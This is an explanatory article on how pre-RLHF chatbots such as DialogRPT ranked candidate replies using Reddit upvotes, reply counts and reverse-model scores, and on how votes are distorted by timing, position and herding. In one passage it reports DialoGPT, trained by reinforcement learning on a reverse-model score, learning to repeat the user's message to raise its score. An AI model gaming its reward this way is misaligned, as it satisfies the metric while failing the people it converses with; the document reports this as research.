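# Ranking chatbot replies by Reddit upvotes and reply counts before RLHF

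## Why chatbot researchers turned to Reddit votes

Ranking replies by Reddit feedback is a way to choose what a chatbot sends next. On the discussion site Reddit, users answer one another's comments and vote them up or down, which leaves a public record of how people reacted to each comment. The main system that uses this feedback is DialogRPT, a set of Microsoft Research models that Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) described in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*. Each model takes a conversation so far (the context) and one reply to it (the response), and estimates either how much reaction the response would draw or how human it looks. A chatbot can then produce several responses to the same context and send the one with the highest score, a procedure known as response ranking.

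Researchers used this method from about 2016 to 2020, when chatbots had become fluent but were often dull, and when training them on preference labels collected for the purpose was not yet normal practice. Votes and reply counts are engagement signals, which a website records as people react to posts, without asking anyone to judge quality. The main question about the method is whether these signals can substitute for such judgements.

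### Training on the next human reply

The chatbots were open-domain, meaning that people could talk to them about anything and no booking or purchase marked a successful conversation. Developers trained them to predict the next reply in large collections of real or scripted talk, such as Twitter threads and film subtitles. Given a context, the model assigns a probability to every possible first word of the reply, then to every possible second word given the first, and so on. Training adjusts the model to increase the probability of the actual reply, which is the product of the probabilities of its words.

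A common yardstick was perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a response of N words, w₁ to w_N, to a context c:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(wₙ | c, w₁ … wₙ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 5 means that the predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among five equally likely words. Lower perplexity means that the text was more predictable, so training a model to give human replies a high probability is the same as training it to lower their perplexity.

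A model can predict replies well and still be dull to talk to. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) lists the most likely answers to simple questions from a model trained on 20 million exchanges from film subtitles. For "How old are you?" the top answer was "I don't know", with an average log-probability of −0.79, while "Twenty-five" was far down the list at −1.64. If those are natural logarithms per word, the perplexities are about 2.2 and 5.2. "I don't know" is a common phrase, appearing in about 0.45% of the subtitle sentences, whereas the probability of a real age is spread over dozens of numbers and several ways of stating each. Always picking the most likely response makes such evasive answers even more common, and four stock phrases of this sort made up 32% of the replies that the standard model generated for film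 dialogue.

A reply such as "I don't know" is not wrong on its own, since people do say it. Li and colleagues noted that one such reply might pass unnoticed, but a program that always gave them would seem uncooperative. Gao and colleagues gave the example of answering "I love NLP!" (natural language processing) with "Me too!". The response is relevant and plausibly human, but it gives the other person almost nothing to respond to.

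### Generating several replies and ranking them

One remedy changed how the chatbot chose its reply without changing its training. The generator writes several candidates for the same context, a separate scorer rates each one, and the chatbot sends the best. Candidates can come from random sampling, which picks likelier words more often, or from beam search, which builds many sentences in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. The simplest scorer is the generator's own probability, or forward perplexity. This does little to reduce dullness, since it rewards the same predictability that produced the stock phrases.

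Li and colleagues replaced that score with one based on mutual information, which measures how much a context and a response tell about each other. For a context c and a response r it is

log [ p(c, r) / ( p(c) p(r) ) ] = log p(r | c) − log p(r)

The second term is the probability of the response in general, whatever came before it. Subtracting it penalises replies that are likely everywhere. A weight λ sets the size of the penalty, so the score becomes log p(r | c) − λ log p(r). Bayes' theorem turns this into another form:

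(1 − λ) log p(r | c) + λ log p(c | r)

The term −λ log p(c) is the same for every candidate, so it can be dropped. This leaves a forward model, which predicts the response from the context, and a reverse model, which predicts the context from the response. The reverse model penalizes generic replies. Thousands of different messages could precede "I don't know", so the model gives each of them a low probability. It gives a question about age a higher probability when the reply is "Twenty-four", because that reply probably answers such a question.

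Each form had a practical defect. Subtracting log p(r) penalises fluent language along with dull language, and the model produced ungrammatical sentences, so Li and colleagues applied the penalty only to the opening words. The reverse model can score only complete responses, and there are too many possible responses to generate them all. They therefore generated a long list of candidates with the forward model and reranked it using the reverse model as well. On Twitter conversations this raised BLEU, a measure of word overlap with replies that people wrote, from 4.31 to 5.22. The share of distinct word pairs in the output rose from 0.107 to 0.270. Crowdworkers also preferred the reranked replies to the ordinary ones, by a modest margin of 0.11 on a sample of 1,000. That preference is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judges had been told to prefer specific replies to generic ones,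 and the formula is designed to favour specific replies.

Reranking also can't produce a good reply if none of the candidates is good. On film dialogue, the candidates were so conservative that the reverse model had little to choose from, and it improved BLEU less than penalising stock phrases during generation did. A later paper, *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018), notes that training a reverse model takes extra time and describes several attempts to make the candidate lists more varied.

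The generator behind DialogRPT was DialoGPT, which Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built at Microsoft from GPT-2, OpenAI's general text generator. They trained it on Reddit comment chains from 2005 to 2017, treating each path from an opening post to a last reply as one conversation. They filtered out web links, offensive language, very long exchanges and some of the blandest replies, which left about 147 million exchanges totaling 1.8 billion words. None of the filters used votes, so a comment that thousands of readers had liked counted the same as a training example as one that nobody had noticed.

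Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each context and kept the one from which a reverse model could best predict the context. They then showed crowdworkers pairs of replies for 2,000 contexts, and three crowdworkers compared each pair. The judges found the reranked replies more relevant than the unranked ones in 52% of judgements, against 40% the other way, and more informative by 54% to 41%. They also slightly preferred the reranked replies to real Reddit comments, by 48% to 43% on relevance. The researchers explained that many real comments are erratic or depend on internet jokes. One judge, for example, objected that the meme "I was today years old when I realized this" did not sound human. If the researchers are right, predicting the average human reply was a doubtful goal, because human replies varied so much in quality.

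Zhang and colleagues also tried training DialoGPT with reinforcement learning to produce replies that the reverse model scored highly. The score rose steadily, but DialoGPT ended up repeating the user's message, because the reverse model could easily predict the message from a copy of it. The same score had improved the replies when it was used only to choose among 16 samples, where such copies were presumably rare.

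A commercial system of the time, XiaoIce, took a more hand-built approach to ranking. Microsoft had launched this companion chatbot in China in May 2014, and Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, counted 660 million users by July 2018. Its candidates came from a database of past conversations, from a collection of quotations and lecture sentences, and from a neural generator. The ranker scored them on four groups of features:

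- fit with the user's latest message;
- fit with the conversation as a whole;
- match with the emotional tone and personality that the designers wanted;
- for replies retrieved from past conversations, similarity between the user's message and the one that the reply had originally answered.

The system then picked at random among the candidates that scored above a threshold. Zhou and colleagues trained the ranker on 50,000 dialogues that people had labelled on a scale from 0 to 2. In one test, the neural generator's replies had an average rating of 0.40 on their own, against 0.87 for retrieved replies. Pooling the two sets of candidates under the same ranker raised the average to 1.09, which is reasonable evidence that even a weak generator is useful when a ranker can discard its bad replies.

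### How chatbot builders measured engagement

XiaoIce's labellers already scored replies for engagement, giving a 0 to a reply likely to end the conversation and a 2 to one likely to keep it going. Zhou and colleagues measured the whole system by conversation-turns per session, the average number of turns between the chatbot and a user in one sitting. The first version of XiaoIce averaged 5, and the versions from August 2016 onwards averaged 23. Conversations between people averaged 9 in the company's own user study.

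More turns per session do not show that a chatbot of 2016 was better at conversation than a person, because the number also depends on who comes back, how much time they have and how easily they can stop, and XiaoIce was always available. Zhou and colleagues knew that the measure could be gamed, since earlier studies had found that a dull but interactive reply such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" could lengthen the conversation in progress. They therefore averaged over millions of users for one to six months, arguing that people do not return to a bot that keeps doing this. That guards against a bot that bores its users, but not against one that holds their attention for reasons other than good conversation. The designers limited sessions to 30 minutes for the sake of users' health, after finding conversations of many hours in the logs. Popularity could also rise without longer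 sessions. When the team tested a new emotion-recognition module on Weibo, a Chinese social network, the number of active users rose from 0.5 million to 5.1 million in three months with no significant change in turns per session.

Amazon faced the same measurement problem in the Alexa Prize, a university competition to build a bot that could hold a social conversation for 20 minutes. At the end of each chat, the user rated, from one to five stars, how they felt about speaking with that bot again. In *On Evaluating and Comparing Conversational Agents*, Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues reported on the 2017 contest, in which sixteen teams competed and users held more than a million conversations. They treated a conversation's number of turns and duration as signs of engagement, and recruited over 2,000 Alexa users to rate conversations on engagement alone.

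Median conversation duration correlated with users' star ratings at 0.81, and the share of incoherent responses correlated slightly more strongly, at −0.88. These correlations appear to compare whole bots, of which there were few, and are less informative about any single conversation. Venkatesh and colleagues also trained a model on about 60,000 conversations to predict the ratings of individual chats from their wording, length and number of turns. Its predictions correlated with the real ratings at only 0.35. They recognised that a chat can run long because the bot keeps misunderstanding the user, but they judged the effect negligible after reading a random sample.

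Ghazarian, Weischedel and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Predictive Engagement* that a conversation can run long because the speakers are confused rather than interested. The number of turns is also known only after the conversation ends, too late to help choose the next reply. To find out whether people could judge how engaging a single response was, the researchers had 49 crowdworkers rate 297 message-and-response pairs from 50 conversations without seeing the rest of the conversation. Five workers rated each pair. Their agreement was 0.52 on kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance, which Ghazarian and colleagues called relatively high for dialogue evaluation. The average rating within a conversation correlated at 0.85 with the engagement score that participants had given the whole conversation. The correlation was 0.72 using only the highest-rated response in each conversation and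 0.49 using only the lowest.

This meant a model could learn to score engagement reply by reply, but it was hard to find enough labels. Ghazarian and colleagues copied each conversation's overall score onto all of its responses to get more training data, although the copied scores correlated at only 0.60 with ratings of the individual responses.

### The argument for votes

Gao and colleagues observed that some human replies are more engaging than others, a difference ignored when a model is trained only to predict the next reply. They thought existing rankers missed this difference too. Forward and reverse perplexity measure whether a response belongs to its context. XiaoIce's ranker combined features its designers had chosen, rather than learning directly from people's reactions. Measures of overlap with a reference reply, or of variety in vocabulary, covered only part of what makes a response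 good.

Their description of XiaoIce is accurate for its main text ranker but not for the whole product. For the part that commented on users' photographs, Zhou and colleagues generated the training ratings automatically, based on how often users had followed up on a comment in the chat logs. So at least one developer was already training a ranker on an engagement signal. But those logs were private to Microsoft, and the signal came only from people talking to XiaoIce.

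Researchers turned to public votes partly because paying people to label enough conversations was too slow and expensive. A context can have many good responses, so a ranker needs a great many examples. XiaoIce's ranker had 50,000 labelled dialogues and *Predictive Engagement* collected ratings for 297 pairs, while DialogRPT's training set had 133 million pairs of replies. Social media held billions of threads with reactions already attached, and the number was growing. Social media researchers had already tried to predict these reactions, but according to Gao and colleagues, nobody had applied that work to dialogue systems.

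Gao and colleagues also argued that a single annotator cannot label how engaging a response is, and that the task calls for something closer to a large collective vote. They reported no experiment to support this, and the agreement that Ghazarian and colleagues found suggests that a handful of annotators can do a reasonable job. A weaker claim seems right, that one person's taste is a noisy guide to what a crowd will enjoy and that averaging over many people helps. Reddit votes average over many people, but those people chose to read the thread and voted for their own reasons. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that social influence and other factors distort the relation between feedback and quality, and they designed their training comparisons to reduce these distortions.

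Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which later became a standard way of training chatbots, relies on people who know that they are judging. Annotators compare replies, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which can score any reply. They then train the chatbot to produce replies that score higher. DialogRPT also learned to score replies from comparisons, but it took them from existing Reddit activity and used the scores only to choose among finished replies. Gao and colleagues suggested that future work could use these scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, though DialoGPT's lapse into parroting a year earlier gave reason to expect trouble.

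## What upvotes and reply counts measure

### Width, Depth and Updown

A Reddit discussion has the shape of a tree. It grows from a post, such as a question, a picture or a link, in one of the site's topic communities, known as subreddits, and any comment can start a branch of its own. For each response, Gao and colleagues took the path from the original post down to the message it answers as the context. They recorded three kinds of reaction to the response:

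- Width is the number of direct replies to it.
- Depth is the length of the longest chain of replies that follows it.
- Updown is its upvotes minus its downvotes.

The paper's worked example is a post with two responses. The first has 17 upvotes and 3 downvotes, so its Updown is 14. Three people replied to it directly, so its Width is 3. The longest chain below it consists of one of those replies and an answer to that reply, so its Depth is 2. The second response has an Updown of 2 and no replies, so its Width and Depth are both 0.

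In this example, all three measures rank the same comment first, but across Reddit as a whole their rankings often differ. Width and Depth had a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means that two measures put comments in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Updown had a correlation of only 0.35 with Width and 0.33 with Depth. Width and Depth are correlated partly by definition, since a comment without replies scores zero on both and a comment with any reply scores at least one on both.

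The weak link between votes and replies suggests that people vote and reply for different reasons. Gao and colleagues guessed that many readers feel an upvote is enough to express agreement or appreciation. Other comments draw replies rather than upvotes because people object to them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Combinatorial Action Space* (He, Ostendorf and colleagues, 2016) notes that a comment with fairly low karma (Reddit's public score, roughly upvotes minus downvotes) quite often leads to more replies, and more popular ones, than a higher-scoring comment.

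Fang, Cheng and Ostendorf (2016), in *Learning Latent Local Conversation Modes for Predicting Community Endorsement in Online Discussions*, tested how well the amount of discussion under a comment predicts its karma. They sorted comments from r/AskMen, r/AskWomen and r/Politics into eight karma levels, from no net upvotes to a small top group. They scored predictions by F1, which combines the share of high-karma comments that a model finds with the share of its picks that are right. On a scale of 0 to 100, guesses based only on how common each level was scored 11 to 17. A model given the number of comments that followed scored 39 to 43, so replies help predict votes but are a poor substitute for them. Under high-karma comments, the number of direct replies usually matched or exceeded the length of the longest reply chain, while under other comments the chain was longer. Upvotes seem to go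 more to comments that many people answer once than to comments that start a long exchange.

People may upvote a reply that leaves the other person with nothing to add, and a reply may keep the conversation going by starting an argument. A chatbot developer therefore has to decide whether to aim for upvotes or replies.

### Unequal attention

Raw counts are hard to compare because a few comments attract most of the reaction. Jaech, Zayats and colleagues (2015) reported in *Talking to the crowd* that Reddit users wrote more than a million comments a day. Slightly more than half of all comments had exactly one point, the score every comment starts with, and only 5% had less than one. Olson (2015), in *Over half of all reddit posts go completely ignored*, collected every post submitted in August 2014 and found that roughly 52% had no net upvotes. A low score therefore usually means that few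 people saw a comment, or that those who did had no strong feelings about it, rather than that readers disliked it.

The rare high scores cause a different problem. Fang and colleagues pointed out that an error of 50 points is minor for a comment with a score of 500 but very large for one with a score of 1, so they predicted levels of karma instead of the exact number.

Scores also depend on where a comment appears. Gao and colleagues noted that a dull comment in a busy thread can get more feedback than an interesting one in a quiet subreddit. Experiments by He and colleagues suggest how large this effect is. They had a program follow long discussions by picking three out of every ten new comments, and added up the karma of its picks. Random picks earned an average of 390 points per discussion in r/todayilearned and 132 in r/AskMen, so a model trained on raw karma could improve its predictions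 just by recognising the subreddit.

### Timing and display order

More people have the chance to read an early comment. Gao and colleagues compared replies to the same message and found that earlier ones tended to get more votes and replies. Fang and colleagues saw the same pattern in the three subreddits they studied, where low-karma comments came later both in the discussion as a whole and among replies to the same comment. They suggested that later comments had fewer readers and that there was less left to say.

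Horne, Adalı and Sikdar (2017), in *Identifying the social signals that drive online discussions*, disagreed in part. They studied 11 subreddits and found that high-scoring comments tended to come later in four of them: r/AskReddit, r/science, r/4chan and r/news. They suggested that a popular r/AskReddit question can stay on Reddit's front page for a day or more, and that each new wave of visitors brings more comments and votes.

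This explanation is plausible, and it suggests how both findings can be true. Horne and colleagues pooled the comments in each subreddit and compared the top tenth by score with the bottom half. A discussion that stays in view for a day gets more voters and more late comments than one that disappears within an hour, so late comments could have high scores on average even if early ones did better within each discussion. The comparison by Gao and colleagues is closer to the task of a ranker that has to choose among replies to one context.

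Part of the advantage of early comments comes from the order in which websites display things. In *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, Stoddard (2015) gives the formula that Reddit used to order the posts within a subreddit:

hot score = log(upvotes − downvotes) − (age in minutes) / 750

If the logarithm in Reddit's post ranking is to base 10, a post needs ten times the score to stay level with one submitted 12.5 hours later. Reddit ranks comments by a different method, but karma still moves the most popular ones to the top. Each vote therefore records one reader's opinion and also affects how many other readers see the comment.

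Stoddard measured how much an early position matters on Hacker News, a site for technology links that works much like Reddit. He selected articles that had entered the main ranking with exactly 3 upvotes, less than 30 minutes after submission. Readers had treated these articles almost identically, and whether one landed on the first page depended on how strong the other articles were at that moment. Articles that started on the first page ended with a median of 35 upvotes, compared with 5 for those that started on the second page and 4 for the third. Few visitors looked beyond the first page, so articles that started further down had little chance to collect votes.

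### Herding

Popular comments on a live site usually have both a prominent position and a high visible score, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, separated them by building their own website. It offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants, most of them recruited through a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to, rate and download the songs. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers divided the other participants among eight "worlds", where people could also see how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. All the songs began with zero downloads, and no world could influence another.

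The researchers ran this design twice. In the first experiment, they placed the songs at random in a grid, so a popular song had a visible download count but no better position. In the second, they listed the songs in a single column, from most to least downloaded. They measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the group that saw no counts.

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group without counts. The same song also did better in some worlds than in others, even though participants were assigned at random. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, which displayed popularity more prominently. Quality still mattered somewhat, since the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

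Krumme and colleagues later reanalysed the data and, according to Stoddard, found that the counts affected which songs people chose to listen to, but not how likely they were to download a song after hearing it. This is encouraging for learning from votes, because if popularity mainly directs attention, comparing items that equally many people have seen removes most of the distortion. The distortion remains if popularity also changes opinions. In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts (*Leading the Herd Astray*, 2008) showed people false counts that made unpopular songs look popular and popular songs look unpopular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

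*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports an experiment on comment voting, which is closer to DialogRPT's case than song downloads are. The researchers worked with a news-discussion site that they could not name for legal reasons, though Aral told MIT News that it operated much like Reddit. Over five months, they randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments. The comments that received an artificial upvote were on average no better than the rest, so any later difference in their ratings had to come from the upvote.

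An artificial upvote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised the final rating by 25% on average. An artificial downvote had no similar lasting effect, because other users tended to correct it. The upward effect varied by topic. Muchnik and colleagues attributed it partly to changed opinions and partly to more people voting, so the upvote affected more than how much attention a comment received. A bias of 25% could easily reverse the order of two comments with similar scores, but it would not put a comment with 5 points ahead of one with 50. DialogRPT's designers later required a minimum gap in feedback between the replies they compared, which gives some protection against herding of this size.

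Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger of the University of Notre Dame ran a similar test on Reddit. Every two minutes from September 2013 to January 2014, their program found the newest post and randomly upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone, according to Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit*. The effects were large enough that the researchers called for measures against this kind of manipulation.

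Reddit has offered a partial remedy since 2013. Moderators can hide comment scores for a fixed period so that early voters can't see how others have voted (Tausczik and Cupani, *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit*). DialogRPT's training comments date from 2011 and 2012, before this option existed.

### How closely votes follow quality

Good material can also fail to attract upvotes. Eric Gilbert of Georgia Tech studied this problem after his students complained that links they posted on Reddit got little attention but became popular when somebody else posted them later. Nieman Lab's *On Reddit, good links rise to the top* (2013) reported his finding that 52% of the links that became popular had already been posted at least once by a different user, without success. Gilbert's data were images, which are easy to recognise when they are reposted. He blamed the failures on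 a shortage of votes on new submissions, since most users leave the sorting of new material to others.

Stoddard found that reposting partly makes up for this. He traced 61,110 YouTube videos that users had posted to r/videos in 2012, and counted a post as popular if its score was in the top 10%. Among the popular videos with over a million YouTube views, only 59% had succeeded on their first submission to Reddit, and the rest needed another attempt. Users also posted such videos more often, an average of 3.6 times each compared with 1.5 for all videos, which gave them more chances. Comments rarely get a second chance, because each belongs to one conversation and most readers have left by the time anyone could repeat it. Reddit's comments therefore probably include many good replies with no votes and no answers.

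Stoddard's main question was how well votes track quality among the posts that people do notice. He defined an article's quality as the score it would get if the site showed it to the same number of randomly chosen users as every other article, with no sign of its current popularity. Nobody can observe that score, so he estimated it from votes recorded every ten minutes over about two weeks in 2014, on Hacker News and five subreddits. His model assumed that the number of votes an article receives in one interval varies at random around an average of

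exp( p + q + a × age + b × log(score) )

The term p depends on the article's position on the page, and q depends on the article itself. The other two terms account for interest fading over time and for people reacting to the score they see. The model can estimate p and q separately because each article appears in several positions and many articles pass through each position. For Reddit, Stoddard then multiplied exp(q), the article's part, by the share of its votes that were upvotes minus the share that were downvotes.

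Stoddard checked the method on the data from the song experiments. Using only the worlds with visible counts, it predicted the relative number of downloads in the random-order group well. On Reddit, the rank correlation between estimated quality and final score ranged from 0.54 in r/worldnews to 0.75 in r/todayilearned, and on Hacker News it was 0.80. All but one of the sites and subreddits exceeded the 0.57 found in the song experiments. Mediocre articles seldom became the most popular ones. The relationship was stronger than Stoddard had expected. Gao and colleagues cite his work as a warning that posts of similar quality can get very different scores. That is also true, but his overall conclusion is more favourable to votes.

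Stoddard's estimates probably overstate how closely votes track quality, for at least two reasons. He calculated quality and popularity from the same votes, so a lucky article would score higher on both. He also had to leave out articles with too few observations. Of about 5,000 articles submitted to Hacker News during the study, only 1,500 reached the main ranking, and the typical Reddit article in his data had 38 votes. In two subreddits, the full model implied that posts in positions 200 to 300 had more viewers than those in the top 50. Stoddard removed the term for visible scores there, so he could not always distinguish the effect of herding from that of position.

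His results also concern links, and he excluded subreddits devoted to discussion. He uses "quality" to mean what a site's users would vote for under fair conditions, which may differ from what makes a good reply in a private conversation. A joke that works in front of thousands of readers may be tiresome from a chatbot. Fairer votes would not fix this, and only comparing votes with people's judgements of chatbot replies can show how much it matters.

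### Predicting karma from the text

Before DialogRPT, several groups tried to predict the popularity of Reddit posts and comments from their wording, and they faced the same distortions. One way to reduce these was to hold the content constant. Lakkaraju, McAuley and Leskovec (2013) compared repeated submissions of the same image to Reddit, so any difference in success had to come from the title, the subreddit, the time, the number of earlier submissions or chance. According to Stoddard's summary of their results, the wording of the title played a large role. Tan and colleagues applied the idea to Twitter in 2014, using pairs of nearly identical tweets on the same topic by the same author.

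Comments are rarely duplicated, so Jaech and colleagues compared comments with the same topic and subreddit and roughly the same starting time. They took sets of ten comments posted consecutively in a single discussion, within a short time, and tried to rank each set by the karma the comments eventually received. The ranker could use the preceding discussion but not the votes, like an early reader. The data covered a few weeks of discussion in six subreddits, with between 3,000 and 12,000 posts from each. The researchers downloaded the comments at least 48 hours after each post because most discussions had finished by then.

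They used a ranking SVM (support vector machine), a method that learns from pairs of comments which one has more karma and then puts a whole list in order. Its inputs were features that the researchers had designed:

- the comment's timing and its place in the tree of replies;
- the author's reputation;
- signs of information, such as length, names, web links and phrases new to the discussion;
- counts of punctuation and types of word;
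- the likelihood of a reply, predicted from the words;
- similarity in topic to the post and to the comment it answered;
- mood, including politeness, argumentativeness and profanity;
- resemblance to the usual style of each subreddit.

The main test was precision at 1, the percentage of lists in which the top-ranked comment had the most karma. The table compares a random order, a ranker that used only timing and tree position, and one that could use all the features. Random ordering scores above 10% because several comments in a list can tie for first. The last column gives pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the ranker picked the comment with more karma, where chance is 50%.

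| Subreddit | Random order | Timing and position | All features | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/askscience | 15.9% | 21.8% | 25.3% | 61.3% |
| r/Fitness | 19.4% | 22.1% | 27.3% | 57.5% |
| r/politics | 18.5% | 24.7% | 26.4% | 58.0% |
| r/AskWomen | 17.6% | 24.9% | 28.0% | 59.7% |
| r/AskMen | 18.2% | 31.4% | 29.1% | 60.6% |
| r/worldnews | 15.4% | 24.5% | 23.3% | 57.3% |
| Average | 17.5% | 24.9% | 26.6% | 59.1% |

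Most of the improvement over chance came from timing and position. The other features added less than two percentage points on average, and they made the result worse in r/AskMen and r/worldnews. The short window did not remove the influence of timing and position, because the ten comments could still be minutes apart and could answer different messages in more or less visible parts of the tree. DialogRPT later removed one of these differences by comparing only replies to the same message.

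The low average pairwise accuracy of 59.1% does not prove that wording is unimportant, because the features were crude by later standards and most comments had so few votes that the order of many pairs was close to arbitrary. Jaech and colleagues also tried two other comparisons. Their model told comments with positive karma from those with negative karma with an average accuracy of 79.6%, although it did worse than chance in r/askscience. It separated high karma from middling karma with an accuracy of only 61.7%. In most subreddits, it was therefore easier to recognise a comment that people disliked than to tell a popular comment from an ordinary one. Choosing among several acceptable chatbot replies is more like the harder task.

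Commenters' reputations had little effect. Jaech and colleagues found that the participant with the best record of well-received comments wrote the top comment in 0.3% of discussions in r/politics and 9.3% in r/askscience, where expertise counts for more. A ranker trained on votes to score chatbot replies therefore loses little by using only the text and ignoring who wrote it.

Fang and colleagues gave their model a description of each comment's situation, including its timing and the replies that eventually followed, rather than comparing comments from similar situations. The model then learned how much weight to give the text. With the situation alone, the average F1 score was 47 to 51 in the three subreddits. Adding the text raised it by 1 to 2 points. The model gave the text less weight in the busy parts of a discussion, where karma was high, than in the quiet parts. In r/AskMen and r/AskWomen,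 the weight in the busy parts was about two-thirds as large.

The researchers suggest that people may be herding, or endorsing what others already endorse, so the details of a comment matter less. Another possible explanation is that the model was given each comment's reply count, and people had read the comment before replying. If good wording attracts replies, the count already reflects part of the wording's effect, and the text has less to add.

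Horne and colleagues sampled about 10,000 discussions from each of 11 subreddits and trained a simple linear model to predict every comment's score from its timing, mood, content and relevance. A version with timing and mood features ranked the right comment first in 67% of discussions in r/worldnews and 41% in r/askscience. They described this as two to three times better than Jaech and colleagues' results in the same subreddits.

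The comparison is unfair because the tasks were different. Jaech and colleagues always ranked ten comments from a short window, whereas Horne and colleagues ranked all the comments under a post, regardless of timing, and accepted posts with as few as five. Their discussions averaged about five comments before they removed the shortest discussions, so many of the lists must have been short. With five comments, a random guess is right a fifth of the time. Horne and colleagues also tested a model that used timing alone, and its precision at 1 was exactly zero in all 11 subreddits. Even a random order would sometimes be right, so this baseline looks faulty and can't support their claim that timing alone is a poor predictor.

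Their comparison of subreddits is more useful. Relevance to the post was the only feature associated with higher scores in every subreddit. Readers of r/askscience and r/AskHistorians favoured objective comments in common words, as one might expect where experts explain things to the public. Readers of r/science and r/Bitcoin favoured technical language. Even r/news and r/worldnews differed, with r/news readers favouring comments that were less emotional and less analytical. Jaech and colleagues had also found that the useful features varied between subreddits. An upvote therefore reflects a particular community's taste, and a model trained on many subreddits has to infer that taste from context or learn an average across communities.

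He and colleagues, some of whom worked at Microsoft Research, went beyond prediction and used karma as a reward for reinforcement learning. Their program followed a Reddit discussion as it developed. Whenever ten new comments had appeared below the ones it was following, it chose a few of them to follow next, and its reward was the sum of the karma they eventually received. It learned to estimate the total future reward of each choice:

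r₁ + 0.9 r₂ + 0.81 r₃ + …

where r₁ is the karma from the current choice, r₂ the karma from the next one, and so on. The shrinking weights mean that later karma counts for less. Because the program could follow only branches it had already chosen, a popular comment that led nowhere could cost it later rewards. A version that considered only immediate karma did significantly worse.

The program also had to avoid choosing comments that repeated each other. In one r/askscience discussion, two comments explained that white dwarf stars will eventually cool into black dwarfs. A model that scored each comment separately estimated that adding the second would increase the total reward by 86%. A model that processed the chosen comments together estimated 26%, which seems more sensible for a repeated explanation.

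When choosing three out of ten comments in r/askscience, the best model earned an average of 711 points per discussion, compared with 321 for random choices and 656 for a simple linear model. A search with full knowledge of the final scores earned 2,109, though no program working in real time could be sure of reaching that. The best model closed about a fifth of the gap between random choices and this search, and the linear model achieved most of that gain. A follow-up paper, *Reinforcement Learning with External Knowledge and Two-Stage Q-functions* (He, Ostendorf and He, 2017), improved on these results in five subreddits, partly by giving the program information about world events that people might be discussing.

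In both studies the program only chose among comments that people had written, so it could not learn to write text that would raise its reward. DialoGPT had learned to do this when it began repeating its users' words.

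## How DialogRPT learned to predict feedback

A model trained to predict raw karma would mostly learn to recognise busy threads, so Gao and colleagues trained DialogRPT on comparisons. Each training example has one context and two responses to it, and the model must give the higher score to the response that drew more feedback. The researchers trained separate models for Width, Depth and Updown, each on its own set of pairs.

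### Choosing the pairs

Both responses in a pair answer the same message, so they share a subreddit, a post and a level in the reply tree. This removes the largest distortion, because none of these can explain why one did better. A comment in a quiet subreddit, for example, is never compared with a popular one from the front page. The rule also gives the model the kind of choice a chatbot faces, between several answers to one message.

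The two responses were posted no more than an hour apart. This limits the earlier comment's head start but does not remove it. In a fast-moving discussion, the earlier comment may already be at the top of the page when the later one arrives. The model never sees the posting times. If some kinds of comment, such as quick questions, tend to come early, it could still learn to score their wording higher because of an advantage that came from timing.

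The winner's feedback also has to exceed the loser's by a set margin, since a difference of one or two votes may be chance. Gao and colleagues set two thresholds, one for the difference in raw count and one for the difference in rank among the replies to that context. Using both helps because either measure can mislead on its own. A gap of 20 points means a lot between comments with 1 and 21 points, but little between comments with 1,000 and 1,020. In a thread where every reply has between one and three points, the top and bottom replies are far apart in rank but separated by only two votes.

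Finally, a comment with more downvotes than upvotes can only be the loser of a pair. Without this rule, the least disliked of several bad replies would count as a good example. The rule matters even more for Width and Depth, because an insult can draw dozens of angry answers. However, a provocative comment with 60 upvotes and 50 downvotes can still win on Depth by starting a long argument.

It is unclear how strictly the team applied the margins to the training pairs. Microsoft Research's *DialogRPT*, the guide released with the code, gives the margins as 20 points for Updown, 4 for Width and Depth, and 0.5 for rank, which apparently means half the length of the ranking. According to the guide, the team used these margins only to select cleaner pairs for validation (checking the model during training). Gao and colleagues, however, list the margin among the rules for building pairs, without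 exempting the training pairs. Perhaps the training pairs had a looser margin. Rebuilding the data to check would be difficult, because the Reddit archive used by the extraction code has been removed from its server.

If the training data did include near-ties, many of its labels were close to random. This would slow learning more than it would mislead the model, since random errors tend to cancel out over millions of pairs. A large margin filters out small accidental differences but not consistent distortions, which don't cancel out. In Stoddard's comparison on Hacker News, starting on the first page rather than the second raised the median score by 30 upvotes, which would pass a 20-point margin. Comment threads differ from pages of links, but the same problem arises whenever early votes decide what later readers see, because an accidental early lead can grow past the margin.

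The rules also allow differences in length and author reputation. Reputation probably matters little, because the best-regarded participant rarely wrote the top comment in the discussions that Jaech and colleagues studied. Length matters somewhat more, as the baselines below show.

### How much feedback the data contained

Gao and colleagues describe their training set as 133 million pairs of human feedback data, which overstates how much feedback it contained. Their own breakdown lists 22.3 million pairs for Width, 25.1 million for Depth and 40.7 million for Updown, a total of 88.1 million. The remaining 46 million pairs set a real human response against a fake one, and the real response always wins, whatever its votes. In 40.7 million of these the fake is a human comment taken at random from elsewhere in the data, and in 5.3 million it is a reply written by DialoGPT. They served to train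 the human-like model, which estimates whether a reply is a real answer to its context. (The five sets add up to 134.1 million, slightly more than the advertised number.)

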